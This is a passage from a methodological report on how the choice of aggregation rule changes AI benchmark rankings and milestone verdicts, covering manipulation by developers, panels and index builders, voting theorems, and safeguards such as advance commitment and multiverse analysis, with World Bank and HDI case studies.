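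Poorly matched scales can have the same effect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition between 11 teams in which one part of the score was on a different scale from the rest. Depending on its multiplier, that part either barely affected the ranking or determined it. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, averaged 0.61 between the official ranking and the alternatives, so about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams changed order on average.

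In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined an older leaderboard that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 open models. When they drew the benchmark weights at random, the leader changed in 38 percent of trials. The official leader ranked only 441st on MATH, one of the six. Two of the other benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard counted nearly the same thing twice.

### Same order, different verdict

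A rank correlation compares the order of the models, not the level of their scores. If a new rule lowered every model's score by 20 points, the rank correlation between the old and new scores would be 1, but models that had passed a cut-off might now fail it.

In the *ATLAS* example, a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. Suppose a second model scores 80, 80 and 25, for means of 62 and 46, and a third scores 70, 70 and 20, for means of 53 and 38. Both rules rank the models in the same order, but with a cut-off of 60, two pass under the arithmetic mean and none pass under the harmonic mean.

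In *FinTrace*, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first under three aggregation rules. It scores 0.788 by the mean of its metrics, 0.828 by the median, and 0.826 when the three metrics that software calculates get the same total weight as the six that an AI judge grades. If the cut-off were 0.8, it would pass under every rule except the mean.

The range is much wider in *BankerToolBench*, where GPT-5.4 leads on all of these measures:

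| What counts | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of criteria met | 58% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 80 | 16% |
| Tasks on which all three attempts reach that score | 13% |
| Tasks that meet every critical criterion | 2% |

Lau and colleagues chose the cut-off of 80 because it best predicted whether bankers would say the work needed only light edits or none. Bankers who reviewed work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated none of it ready to send as it was. The checks on the weights show that GPT-5.4 is the best of the nine models, but not how much of a junior banker's work it can do.

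In SWE-fficiency, whether AI matches experts depends on the aggregation rule. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert's speed-up on 258 of the 498 tasks, and its median score was 1.006. It therefore matches the experts by a majority rule or the median, but not by its official score of 0.155.

### When a verdict can change

Suppose that a system scores 130 on language and 80 on planning, where 100 is the human baseline. If language has a weight of w, the arithmetic mean is 130w + 80(1 − w). In general, for scores s₁ and s₂ and a cut-off c, the verdict changes at

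w = (c − s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

which here is 20/50, or 40 percent. The table gives the same calculation for two other means.

| | Score with equal weights | Weight on language needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 105 | 40% |
| Geometric mean | 102 | 46% |
| Harmonic mean | 99 | 52% |

With equal weights, the system passes under the first two rules and fails under the third.

Changing the weights or the type of mean can change the verdict only if the scores fall on both sides of the cut-off. If both scores were above 100, every weighted mean would be too, because a mean always lies between the lowest and highest scores.

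Unless the change in the rule is drastic, it changes the verdict only if the total is also close to the cut-off. Moving a share d of the weight from one component to another changes the arithmetic mean by d times the difference between their scores. In the example, moving 10 percent of the weight from language to planning lowers the total by 5 points, which is just enough to bring it down to 100. If the total had been 115, the same change would not have changed the verdict.

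Weak correlation between components matters mainly for rankings. Changing the rule can reverse the order of two systems only if each scores higher on some component, which happens more often when the components are weakly correlated. If two components correlate at r across models, no composite can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. Among 188 models that Sha and Zhao examined separately, the mathematics and reasoning benchmarks MATH and MuSR correlated at −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42, so a single ranking of those models can't represent both abilities well.

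When a verdict depends on a cut-off, the choice of weights can change it even if the components are strongly correlated. If every model scores 50 points lower on planning than on language, the two components are perfectly correlated and no change of weights can alter the order of the models. But the weights still determine how many models reach a combined score of 100.

These conditions fit the seven cases fairly well. The choice of mean greatly changed GPT-5's AGI score because the model's profile was very uneven, and Anthropic's verdict could depend on a single word because the estimated acceleration was very close to 2.

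A dispute over the rule may not last long. On GDPval, GPT-5 failed and GPT-5.2 Pro passed regardless of how ties were counted. While models improve that quickly, they may be near a cut-off, where the rule can change the verdict, for only a few months. A dispute could last longer if one component doesn't improve, as might happen with memory storage in the AGI score.

### Who checks the rule

Most of the reassuring results come from people who tested their own benchmarks. They would like their rankings to look solid, and they choose which alternatives to try and which to publish. Lau and colleagues tripled the weight of one category at a time, a milder test than the random weights Sha and Zhao used on someone else's leaderboard. Chen and colleagues, who found the most serious problem, were also outsiders. But outsiders are biased towards finding problems, since an audit that finds nothing wrong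 attracts less attention.

Some authors report results that weaken their own rankings. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models change their register when prompted, finds the same top four under every composite rule tried, but calls the order within the top three "an artefact of the weights". *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioral experiments, finds the same order under four sets of weights when all sessions count. But it also reports that second to fourth place depend on whether to include all sessions or only the measurable ones, so only first place is secure among the four models compared.

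A stable ranking can still be manipulated. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the arithmetic mean is among the rules least robust to training on the tests. Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. In *FinTrace*, replacing the AI judge lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.788 to 0.767 but left it in first place. The paper advises readers to use its scores to compare models under the same judge, not as absolute values.

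## How easily each rule can be manipulated

Someone who wants a particular verdict can try to get it in three ways. A developer can raise a model's scores by training it on the tests. The person who builds a composite measure can choose which components count. If a panel decides, a member can exaggerate their opinion. A rule that resists one of these methods may be very vulnerable to another.

### Training on the tests

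*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats tests as voters that rank models, the candidates, by score. Training a model on a test's questions moves that model up the test's ranking without changing the order of the others, like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. The study measures a rule's resistance to manipulation by the smallest number of tests a developer must train a model on for it to come first overall.

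For the arithmetic mean there is a simple theorem. Let m be the number of tests and Δ the gap between the leader's mean and the model's. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the most that training could add to the model's score on each test, from largest to smallest. The number of tests needed is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 60, 50 and 40 on five tests, and the leader's mean is 80. The model's mean is 64, so it needs 5 × 16 = 80 more points in total to match the leader. If training can produce perfect scores, the model can gain 60 points on the fifth test and 50 on the fourth, so training on those two tests is enough.

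The study also covers three other rules. Under the median, the developer has to raise enough scores to match the highest median among rival models. Under pairwise majority, the model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tests. The mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over all tests.

The researchers calculated the number of tests for every model on two leaderboards. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models. The version of MMLU they used has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and results for 22 models. The table gives the number for the median model overall and for the median model in the top quarter by mean score.

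| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 18 | 44.5 | 21 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 9 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Median | 12 | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 12 | 29 | 18 |

The top quarter of models matters more in practice, because a developer whose model is far behind has little chance of first place. On MMLU, a strong model needs only six or seven of the 57 subjects to reach first place under the mean, but 21 under the mean win rate.

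The mean win rate is harder to manipulate by training a model for one test because it ignores the size of a win. Beating every rival by 40 points counts the same as beating them by one. Under the mean, a perfect score on one test can make up for falling behind on several others.

The ranking of the other rules is less clear. The mean is the easiest to manipulate on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard the median model needs one more task under the mean than under the median. The researchers also divided each count by a measure of how much useful improvement was available to the model. After this adjustment, the mean is harder to manipulate than the median on both leaderboards, and the mean win rate is still the hardest. The mean's low counts therefore partly reflect how much room the models had to improve on a few tests.

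The study also assumes that training always gives a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. Suppose the leader scores 80 on each of 24 tests and another model scores 60. With perfect scores, the second model needs to train on 12 tests to match the leader's mean. If training raises its scores only to 90, it needs 16 tests, and if only to 80, it needs all 24. The published counts for the mean are therefore close to a worst case.

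Under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This difficulty wouldn't protect a real leaderboard, because the researchers found exact answers for all 4,507 models with ordinary software.

The mean win rate is vulnerable in a different way, because it depends on which models are on the list. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, so A's mean win rate is 67 percent and B's is 33 percent. B's developer then enters two more models. Both lose to A and B on the first two tests, and on the third they finish behind B but ahead of A. A stays at 67 percent, but B rises to 78 percent and takes the lead, even though neither A nor B has changed.

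Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a similar effect in real data. They ranked 15 language models on accuracy, speed and answer length for questions about world history, then averaged the ranks. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models, originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different scales. For a new leaderboard in 2025, it used mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

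All these counts concern which system ranks first. Most milestones are fixed levels, so other systems' scores don't matter. Suppose a system takes ten tests and the cut-off is 80. In the second column of the table below, the system scores 70 on every test, and the developer can raise the score on any test to 100 by training. In the third column, it scores 90 on every test, and the developer wants the milestone to count as not reached, perhaps to stay below a danger threshold. The developer can lower the score on any test to 60 by using a poor harness.

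| Rule | Tests to raise for a "yes" | Tests to lower for a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Any test | 1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4 | 4 |
| Strict majority | 6 | 5 |
| Minimum (all tests) | 10 | 1 |

The best rule therefore depends on which result developers have a motive to fake. The minimum is the safest of the four if they want to announce a success. If they want to avoid a finding of danger, the "any" rule is safest, because they would have to hide the ability on every test.

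### Choosing the tests

Choosing the tests takes less effort than training on them, and critics can do it as easily as developers. If a system has ten scores of 70 and the cut-off is 80, an enthusiast can add tests on which it scores 100 until the verdict becomes "reached". If it has ten scores of 90 instead, a skeptic can add tests on which it scores 0 until the verdict becomes "not reached".

| Rule | Tests scored 100 that the enthusiast must add | Tests scored 0 that the skeptic must add |
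|---|---|---|
| Any test | 1 | never succeeds |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 6 | 1 |
| Strict majority | 11 | 10 |
| Minimum (all tests) | never succeeds | 1 |

The arithmetic mean favors the skeptic here because the cut-off is near the top of the scale. A perfect score is only 20 points above 80, while a zero is 80 points below it. In general, if n tests have a mean of s and every added test has a score of x, the mean reaches the cut-off c when the number of added tests is

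n × (c − s) / (x − c)

which for the enthusiast is 10 × 10 / 20 = 5.

An enthusiast cannot manipulate the minimum, because no number of good results can raise the lowest one. But a skeptic can block the milestone with a single test that the system fails, however minor the skill, and there will nearly always be one. GPT-5 scored no points for moving a mouse pointer in the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Under a minimum over all the narrow abilities, that score alone would have ruled out counting GPT-5 as AGI.

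The minimum also doesn't stop an enthusiast from leaving out tests that the system would fail. If a system scores 90 on nine tests and 10 on the tenth, it fails under the minimum, but it passes easily if someone drops the tenth test. Under the mean or the majority, it passes with or without that test. Anyone who uses the minimum therefore has to guard against both additions to the list of tests and omissions from it.

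A strict majority is hard for either side to manipulate in this example, because each has to add about as many tests as there were at the start. That is partly because all ten scores began on the same side of the cut-off. If five of the ten had passed, one added pass would have produced a majority. The majority also loses its advantage over the mean when the added scores are less extreme. If the enthusiast can find only tests on which the system scores 85, it would take 20 of them to raise the mean to 80 but still only 11 to produce a majority, because a narrow pass counts as much as a perfect score.

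The more serious objection to a majority rule is that it ignores how badly a component fails. This may be acceptable for a claim about breadth, such as "AI can do most of these jobs". But a majority rule would be a poor way to decide whether an AI can replace a doctor, because a doctor's worst mistakes matter more than the number of tasks done well.

Requiring a larger share of passes is a compromise that makes manipulation harder for the enthusiast but easier for the skeptic. If a system must pass 80 percent of the tests, as with Marcus and Brundage's eight out of ten tasks, the enthusiast needs 40 extra tests instead of 11, and the skeptic needs only 3 instead of 10.

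Raising the share further brings the rule closer to the minimum. No share makes both kinds of manipulation hard, so the choice of share should depend on which mistake would be worse. An author can limit both kinds of manipulation by committing to a list of tests in advance.

### Copies and near-copies

The easiest test to add is one that closely resembles a test already on the list. If a model is good at programming, its developer can propose five programming tests when one would be enough, and each of the five may be reasonable on its own.

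Under the arithmetic mean, listing a test five times gives it five times the weight. Copies also affect medians and majorities. A copy with the same score doesn't affect the minimum or the "any" rule. Repeated runs can lower the minimum, though, because each run is another chance to fail. A system that passes a test 95 percent of the time will pass all of five independent runs only 77 percent of the time.

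The natural remedy is for similar tests to share their weight. For exact copies this is easy, but a rule that recognizes only exact copies fails as soon as someone changes a few questions. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights that also handle near-copies. They assume that the designer can measure a distance between any two tests, and they ask for five properties:

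- Every test gets some weight.
- Tests in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Tests that are almost identical get almost equal weights.
- A small change to a test changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of one test hardly affects the weights of tests that are far from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that under the stronger requirement that a group of near-copies always has the same total weight as the single test they resemble, tiny differences between the copies would have large effects on their weights. Suppose two very different tests have half the weight each, and three near-copies replace the second one. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them a sixth. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the pair counts as one test within the group, so the third gets a quarter and each of the pair gets an eighth. All three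 may be almost indistinguishable in both cases. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let the group's total weight vary a little, and they prove that weights with all five properties exist when the tests can be represented as points in ordinary geometric space.

The method needs a measure of distance between tests, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the designer, so whoever chooses the measure can still manipulate the result. A skeptic could argue that five programming tests are near-copies and should share one weight, while the developer could argue that they cover different skills. Still, a single measure that applies to every pair of tests is harder to skew in favor of one model than a list of weights set one at a time.

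Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried a version of this on 148 benchmarks whose results developers had published for 354 model configurations. A language model turned a description of each benchmark into a point in space, so that similar descriptions ended up close together. The weight of benchmark i is then proportional to

1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between benchmarks i and j, the sum runs over all benchmarks including i itself, and h sets how close two benchmarks must be to count as similar. An exact copy has a distance of zero and adds 1 to the sum. If a benchmark far from all others appears five times, each listing gets a fifth of the original weight.

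To test the method, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks in turn, added four copies of each and recalculated the ranking. Under plain averaging of standardized scores, models moved by an average of 5.9 places. Adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but keeping equal weights reduced the average to 1.95 places. Adding the similarity weights reduced it to 0.63. Most of the improvement therefore came from the difficulty adjustment. Even with both, one model moved 44 places in the worst case. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average rose to 0.96 places, and someone who deliberately disguised a copy could perhaps distort the ranking more.

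Similarity weights work less well when results are missing. Developers had published only about 10 percent of the possible scores, so a model often has a score on one of several similar benchmarks and none on the rest. If a benchmark has four copies and a model has a score only on the original, that score gets a fifth of the intended weight. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places under similarity weights, slightly worse than the 0.68 under equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced the average movement to 0.15 places by calculating separate weights for each model from the benchmarks on which it has scores.

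The similarity weights defend against repetition, but there is little evidence that they otherwise give a better ranking. They did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Two tests with similar descriptions can also still measure different things, and the OECD handbook gave the same reason for not cutting the weight of every correlated pair.

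### Votes on a panel

A panel of experts may have to judge something that no test measures well, such as how much AI has accelerated research. Suppose the milestone is a factor of 2, and five members estimate the factor at 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.4. The mean is 1.9, so the milestone has not been reached. If the last member says 3 instead, the mean rises to 2.02 and the milestone counts as reached. Other members who expect this have a reason to exaggerate too, and the result can then depend on who is willing to name the most extreme figure.

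The median is 1.8 in both cases. A member whose estimate is above the median can't raise it by naming a higher figure, and can change it only by naming a figure below it, which moves the result further from their own estimate. The same holds in reverse for members below the median, and the member in the middle already has the result they want. So nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. A rule with this property is called strategy-proof.

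The argument assumes that each member prefers a result closer to their own figure. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a member's satisfaction is highest at one figure and falls on either side of it. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which each voter reports only their preferred figure. He showed that concern about strategic voting justifies the central role of the median among rules that treat voters equally and never choose a result when everyone would prefer another.

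Moulin's family of rules includes more than the ordinary median, because the designer may add fixed votes, called phantom voters. With five real members and four phantoms, the result is the fifth-highest of nine figures. If two phantoms are very low and two are very high, the result is the ordinary median of the real estimates. If all four are very high, the result is the highest real estimate, so a "yes" needs only one member with an estimate above 2. If three are very high and one is very low, the result is the second-highest real estimate, so a "yes" needs two such members.

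A cautious laboratory can treat a danger threshold as reached when as few as one or two of five members say so, instead of requiring a simple majority. Members still gain nothing by exaggerating, as long as the laboratory sets the required number before it hears their answers.

Members can still gain by misstating their beliefs about the facts under a strategy-proof rule. Suppose the member who believes the factor is 1.8 owns shares in the company and wants the panel to report 2.3 or more. If this member says 2.5, the median becomes 2.3 and the milestone counts as reached. In Moulin's terms the member has reported truthfully, because the rule concerns the result people want, whatever their reasons. The median limits each member's influence, since no single member can move the result past the next member's estimate, while under the mean one member can move it as far as the scale allows.

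Averages also let a few extreme answers dominate when nobody is cheating, as in Anthropic's staff survey on productivity.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two famous theorems seem to show that no good rule exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. It concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. In terms of tests and models, it lists five conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of test rankings.
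2. It produces a complete and consistent ranking of the models.
3. If every test ranks model A above model B, so does the rule.
4. The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any other model.
5. No single test always decides the order.

With three or more models and at least two tests, no rule meets all five. The mean win rate fails the fourth, which is why adding Llama 2 could reverse the order of two other models. Pairwise majority fails the second. Gordienko and colleagues compared three older models on accuracy, speed and length of answer in MMLU's formal logic subject. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so none of them is best. They found at least one such cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

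The first condition is often unnecessary, because real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are all single-peaked along the same line. For models, the line might run from small and fast to large and accurate. A measure of speed would rank the smallest model highest, a measure of accuracy would rank the largest highest, and some measures might rank a model in between highest. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU. In 1,426 of them (41 percent), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. A benchmark's author can run this check before relying on pairwise majority.

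Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. An average of scores takes account of how far apart two models are. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that Arrow's result still holds for scores if each voter has their own scale and the scales can't be compared.

Changing the scale of one test can change which model has the higher total. If model A scores 60 out of 100 on one test and 9 out of 10 on another, and model B scores 66 and 5, B leads by 71 to 69. If the second test is marked out of 100 instead, A leads by 150 to 116. Adding scores avoids the impossibility only if a point on one test has a known value in points on the other. Scoring every test from 0 for random play to 100 for a human, as in the Atari games, is meant to provide such a scale, but it works only to the extent that the distance from random to human means the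 same thing on each test.

A meaningful zero on every test can also be enough, since a score then shows whether a model is above or below it. A human baseline could serve as that zero.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the second theorem independently in the 1970s. It concerns voting rules that always choose a single winner. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every such rule either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options, in which each voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, and so on. With honest votes, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who prefers option y to x and x to z, can get a better result by moving x to first place and z to last, which makes x win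 by 52 to 51.

This theorem applies directly to panels. Tests have no preferences to misreport, so it applies to benchmarks only by analogy, with the developer corresponding to someone who bribes voters. The theorem also doesn't cover how difficult manipulation is, such as the difference between 6.5 and 21 MMLU subjects.

Neither theorem rules out a good procedure for most milestones, because both apply only when there are at least three options. Whether a system has reached a milestone is a yes-or-no question, and a majority vote between two answers is strategy-proof. A panel that rates risk as low, medium, high or critical has four options, but they have a natural order. If each member likes a rating less the further it is from their own, preferences are single-peaked, and members can't gain by exaggerating when the panel takes the median rating. That condition could fail if, for instance,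 a member prefers high, then low, and puts medium last because it would add expense without providing protection.

The theorems are a more serious problem for leaderboards, which rank dozens of models on tests that put them in different orders. A company that wants to be first can look for the condition that a leaderboard's rule violates. For example, the company can enter more models if the order of two models depends on which others are listed, or argue for a different scale if the rule averages scores.

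## Procedures that limit the choice of rule after the results

A rule that resists manipulation protects a verdict only if the person reporting it has to use that rule. The hypothetical system in the first section reaches human level by the mean but not by the minimum, so someone who chooses between these formulas after seeing the scores can report either answer. An enthusiast who can choose this way will, in effect, count the milestone as reached if the system passes under any of the formulas. Making one formula stricter doesn't help, because the enthusiast can use another.

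World Bank staff tried out different rules after seeing the draft results of *Doing Business 2018*, part of the bank's annual ranking of about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by outside lawyers for the bank's board, reports that the finished draft in October 2017 put China 85th, down from 78th, while the bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Aides to the bank's president had staff recalculate the rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. According to the investigators, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two, but the same change would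 have helped China's competitors. They instead changed three of China's data points, which raised its score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place. Georgieva said she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (Niepelt, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*).

Because the rule applied to every country, changing it was a clumsy way to help one of them, so the staff changed the data instead. Any procedure that limits the choice of rule therefore has to protect the component data as well.

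### Fixing the rule in advance

To prevent manipulation, the OECD handbook tells index builders to settle their method openly before they construct the index. For an AI milestone, that means publishing a dated list of the components, weights, formula, cut-off, human baseline and harness, and stating how ties and missing results will be treated. Readers can then check whether the announced verdict follows from the list.

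The main drawback of committing to a rule in advance is that authors may later discover a mistake, such as a wrong answer key. They can then report the verdict under the original rule first, followed by the corrected verdict and the reason for the correction.

Advance commitments are also easy to evade. A company can write five and show only the one that gave the result it wanted, unless it has to file them in a public register. It can use a vague word, as Anthropic did with "expect" in its threshold. And a developer that knows how its last model scored can often guess which rule will favor its next model.

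Sandefur and Wadhwa argue in *Chart of the Week #3* that if an innocent change of method had put Chile first in *Doing Business*, the staff would surely have reconsidered it. In their view, the results therefore influenced the method even if nobody meant to punish or reward a country. It is therefore safest to commit to an aggregation rule before the tested model exists, and to have the rule written by someone who has not seen the component scores of earlier models.

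A commitment also has to be in writing. In 2019 a senior manager at the World Bank learned that a planned change to one indicator would lower Azerbaijan's score, and brought the change forward to that year's report. He told investigators that this made the report more accurate. Staff said that doing so broke a policy against announcing and applying a change in the same cycle, but none could produce a written rule.

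### Outside scorers and private tests

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. A second organization's score can therefore change a verdict that is close to the cut-off.

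But the World Bank was an outside scorer, and it sold advice to the governments it rated, including advice on how to improve their ranking. Most of the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed raised this conflict of interest. An organization that rates AI models has a similar problem if it sells services to their developers or depends on them for early access. The developer may also decide which scorer to invite, which model to submit and whether to publish the result. An agreement signed before the test can settle the last two.

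Private test sets guard against training on the questions, but their owner can still change the weights or the cut-off after seeing the scores. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about two points. The highest of the 20 scores will be nearly four points too high on average. Limiting submissions reduces this effect, and publishing every score lets readers see it.

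### Publishing the components

Publishing the component scores lets readers apply a different rule from the one used to report the result. Sandefur and Wadhwa could recalculate Chile's rank because the World Bank had published the scores for each indicator. They had to collect the old rankings from PDF reports, since the bank had left them out of its historical data.

The same scores would not have revealed how staff changed China's rank in 2017, because they had altered data inside the components. In *Doing Business*, an external review of the project, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) recommended publishing each respondent's anonymized answers so that others could repeat the whole calculation. The equivalent for an AI test is to publish a record of every attempt at every task.

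Such records can reveal private questions or help someone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but reporting was inconsistent and particularly weak on sample questions and on how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model.

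*Evaluation Cards*, a broader proposal, combines existing records into one entry per result and traces each score from a family of benchmarks down to the subset of questions and the scoring method. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" can check which part of MATH was used. For the typical benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found only 10.7 percent of the documentation they looked for. Their framework covers advance commitments, but the cards leave these to separate registration systems. A card could therefore be complete even if the developer chose the rule the day before publication.

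Component data are no defense against a selective list of tests, so the report should also name every test that the developer ran.

### Scoring under both versions

When an index changes, its publisher can calculate the results under the old and the new method, so that readers can separate a change in the world from a change in the formula. The Human Development Index (HDI) shows why this is necessary. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates it from life expectancy, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas before and after 2010. With L, E and Y for the three components, they are

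old HDI = (L + E + Y) / 3

new HDI = (L × E × Y)^(1/3)

Under the new formula, a country with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 drops from 0.40 to 0.36, while one with 0.4 on all three stays at 0.40. The uneven country also gains more than before from improving its weakest area. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05, compared with 0.03 under the old formula.

The change started an argument about Africa, much of it on the blog of New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI). DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) complained that the new method made the continent look worse, but did not allege that anyone intended this. In DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez of UNDP replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions.

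VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that UNDP changed the education and income measures and the limits of the scales along with the formula, so published scores could not show how much the formula mattered. The economist Martin Ravallion therefore applied the old and new formulas to the same 2010 data. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), he reports that the switch to the geometric mean by itself considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

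Rodríguez was right about which reasons should count, and the history supports UNDP's good faith. Critics had objected for 20 years that the old index let income make up fully for poor health. According to the United Nations (2011), the office behind the index used its twentieth anniversary to review such criticisms. Neither that objection nor the timing of the review depended on that year's African scores. The order of countries also changed little. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds considerable agreement between the rankings under the new method and those under its proposed alternatives.

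When the World Bank changed *Doing Business*, it published both versions, but only for the year before each change. It made major changes in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions, so nobody could follow a country from 2014 to 2017 on a single scale. Business Recorder reports that Chile fell from 34th to 57th place in those years, during the presidency of the socialist Michelle Bachelet. In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologized to Chile and hinted at political motives, but withdrew the hint a few days later.

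The audit *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) found no manipulation of Chile's data. Morck and Shou traced the scores to the original questionnaires and compared the two versions of each indicator. Eight of eleven changes lowered Chile's score, two raised it and one had no effect. Most other countries lost points too, and over the three editions Chile's overall score fell only about 0.4 points more than the average.

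That comparison does not explain the change in Chile's rank, because rank depends on the countries with similar scores, not on the average country. Many countries' scores were so close that a change of less than one point had moved China seven places. Romer's recalculation, described in Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018), shows that with the old method Chile would have dropped under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and then stayed roughly level under Bachelet. Sandefur and Wadhwa, at the Center for Global Development, found that Chile's rise and fall disappeared under a fixed method, as did most of India's climb.

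Morck and Shou call the one-year overlap "helpful, but inadequate". They suggest publishing a second, stable series based only on the parts that never changed. For AI, the old and new versions should also both cover several generations of models. This takes some planning, because developers withdraw old models and nobody can then test them on the new version. The publisher should also report each change separately, which Artificial Analysis did not do in September 2026.

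### The verdict under every reasonable rule

Instead of defending one rule, a reporter can publish the verdict under all the rules that a reasonable person might have chosen. This is called multiverse analysis, a name that Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016 for repeating an analysis under every reasonable way of processing the data. *IPMAN* (2026) explains that researchers now also use it for two related methods. Extreme bounds analysis, from 1983, looks for the lowest and highest estimates. Specification curve analysis displays all of them, in four steps:

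1. List the choices, with the reasonable options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way. Each combination is a specification.
3. Calculate the result for each specification.
4. Plot the results from lowest to highest, and mark below each point which options produced it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to AI safety tests, comparing models inside a harness with models that receive the questions directly. Its main curve combines three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating answers the scoring software could not read, for 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. The number of specifications grows quickly with each added choice, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needs six charts to show 960 combinations.

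Suppose an AI system scores 130 on language, 90 on reasoning and 70 on planning, and the milestone requires a weighted mean of at least 100. With equal weights, the system's arithmetic mean is 97, so it fails. If every weight is a multiple of 10 percent and none is zero, there are 36 possible weightings. The table shows how many of them let the system pass, first under three kinds of mean and then under the arithmetic mean with a restriction on the weights.

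| Rules considered reasonable | Weightings | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| Geometric mean | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| Harmonic mean | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Arithmetic mean, language at least 40% | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Arithmetic mean, planning at least 40% | 15 | 1 (7%) |

The first three rows make up 108 specifications. A specification curve would plot their scores in rising order, from 75 to 120, with 78 of the specifications below the cut-off and 30 at or above it. The marks underneath would show that the weight on language matters most. The system fails under all 45 specifications that give language 20 percent or less, and passes under all nine that give it 70 percent or more.

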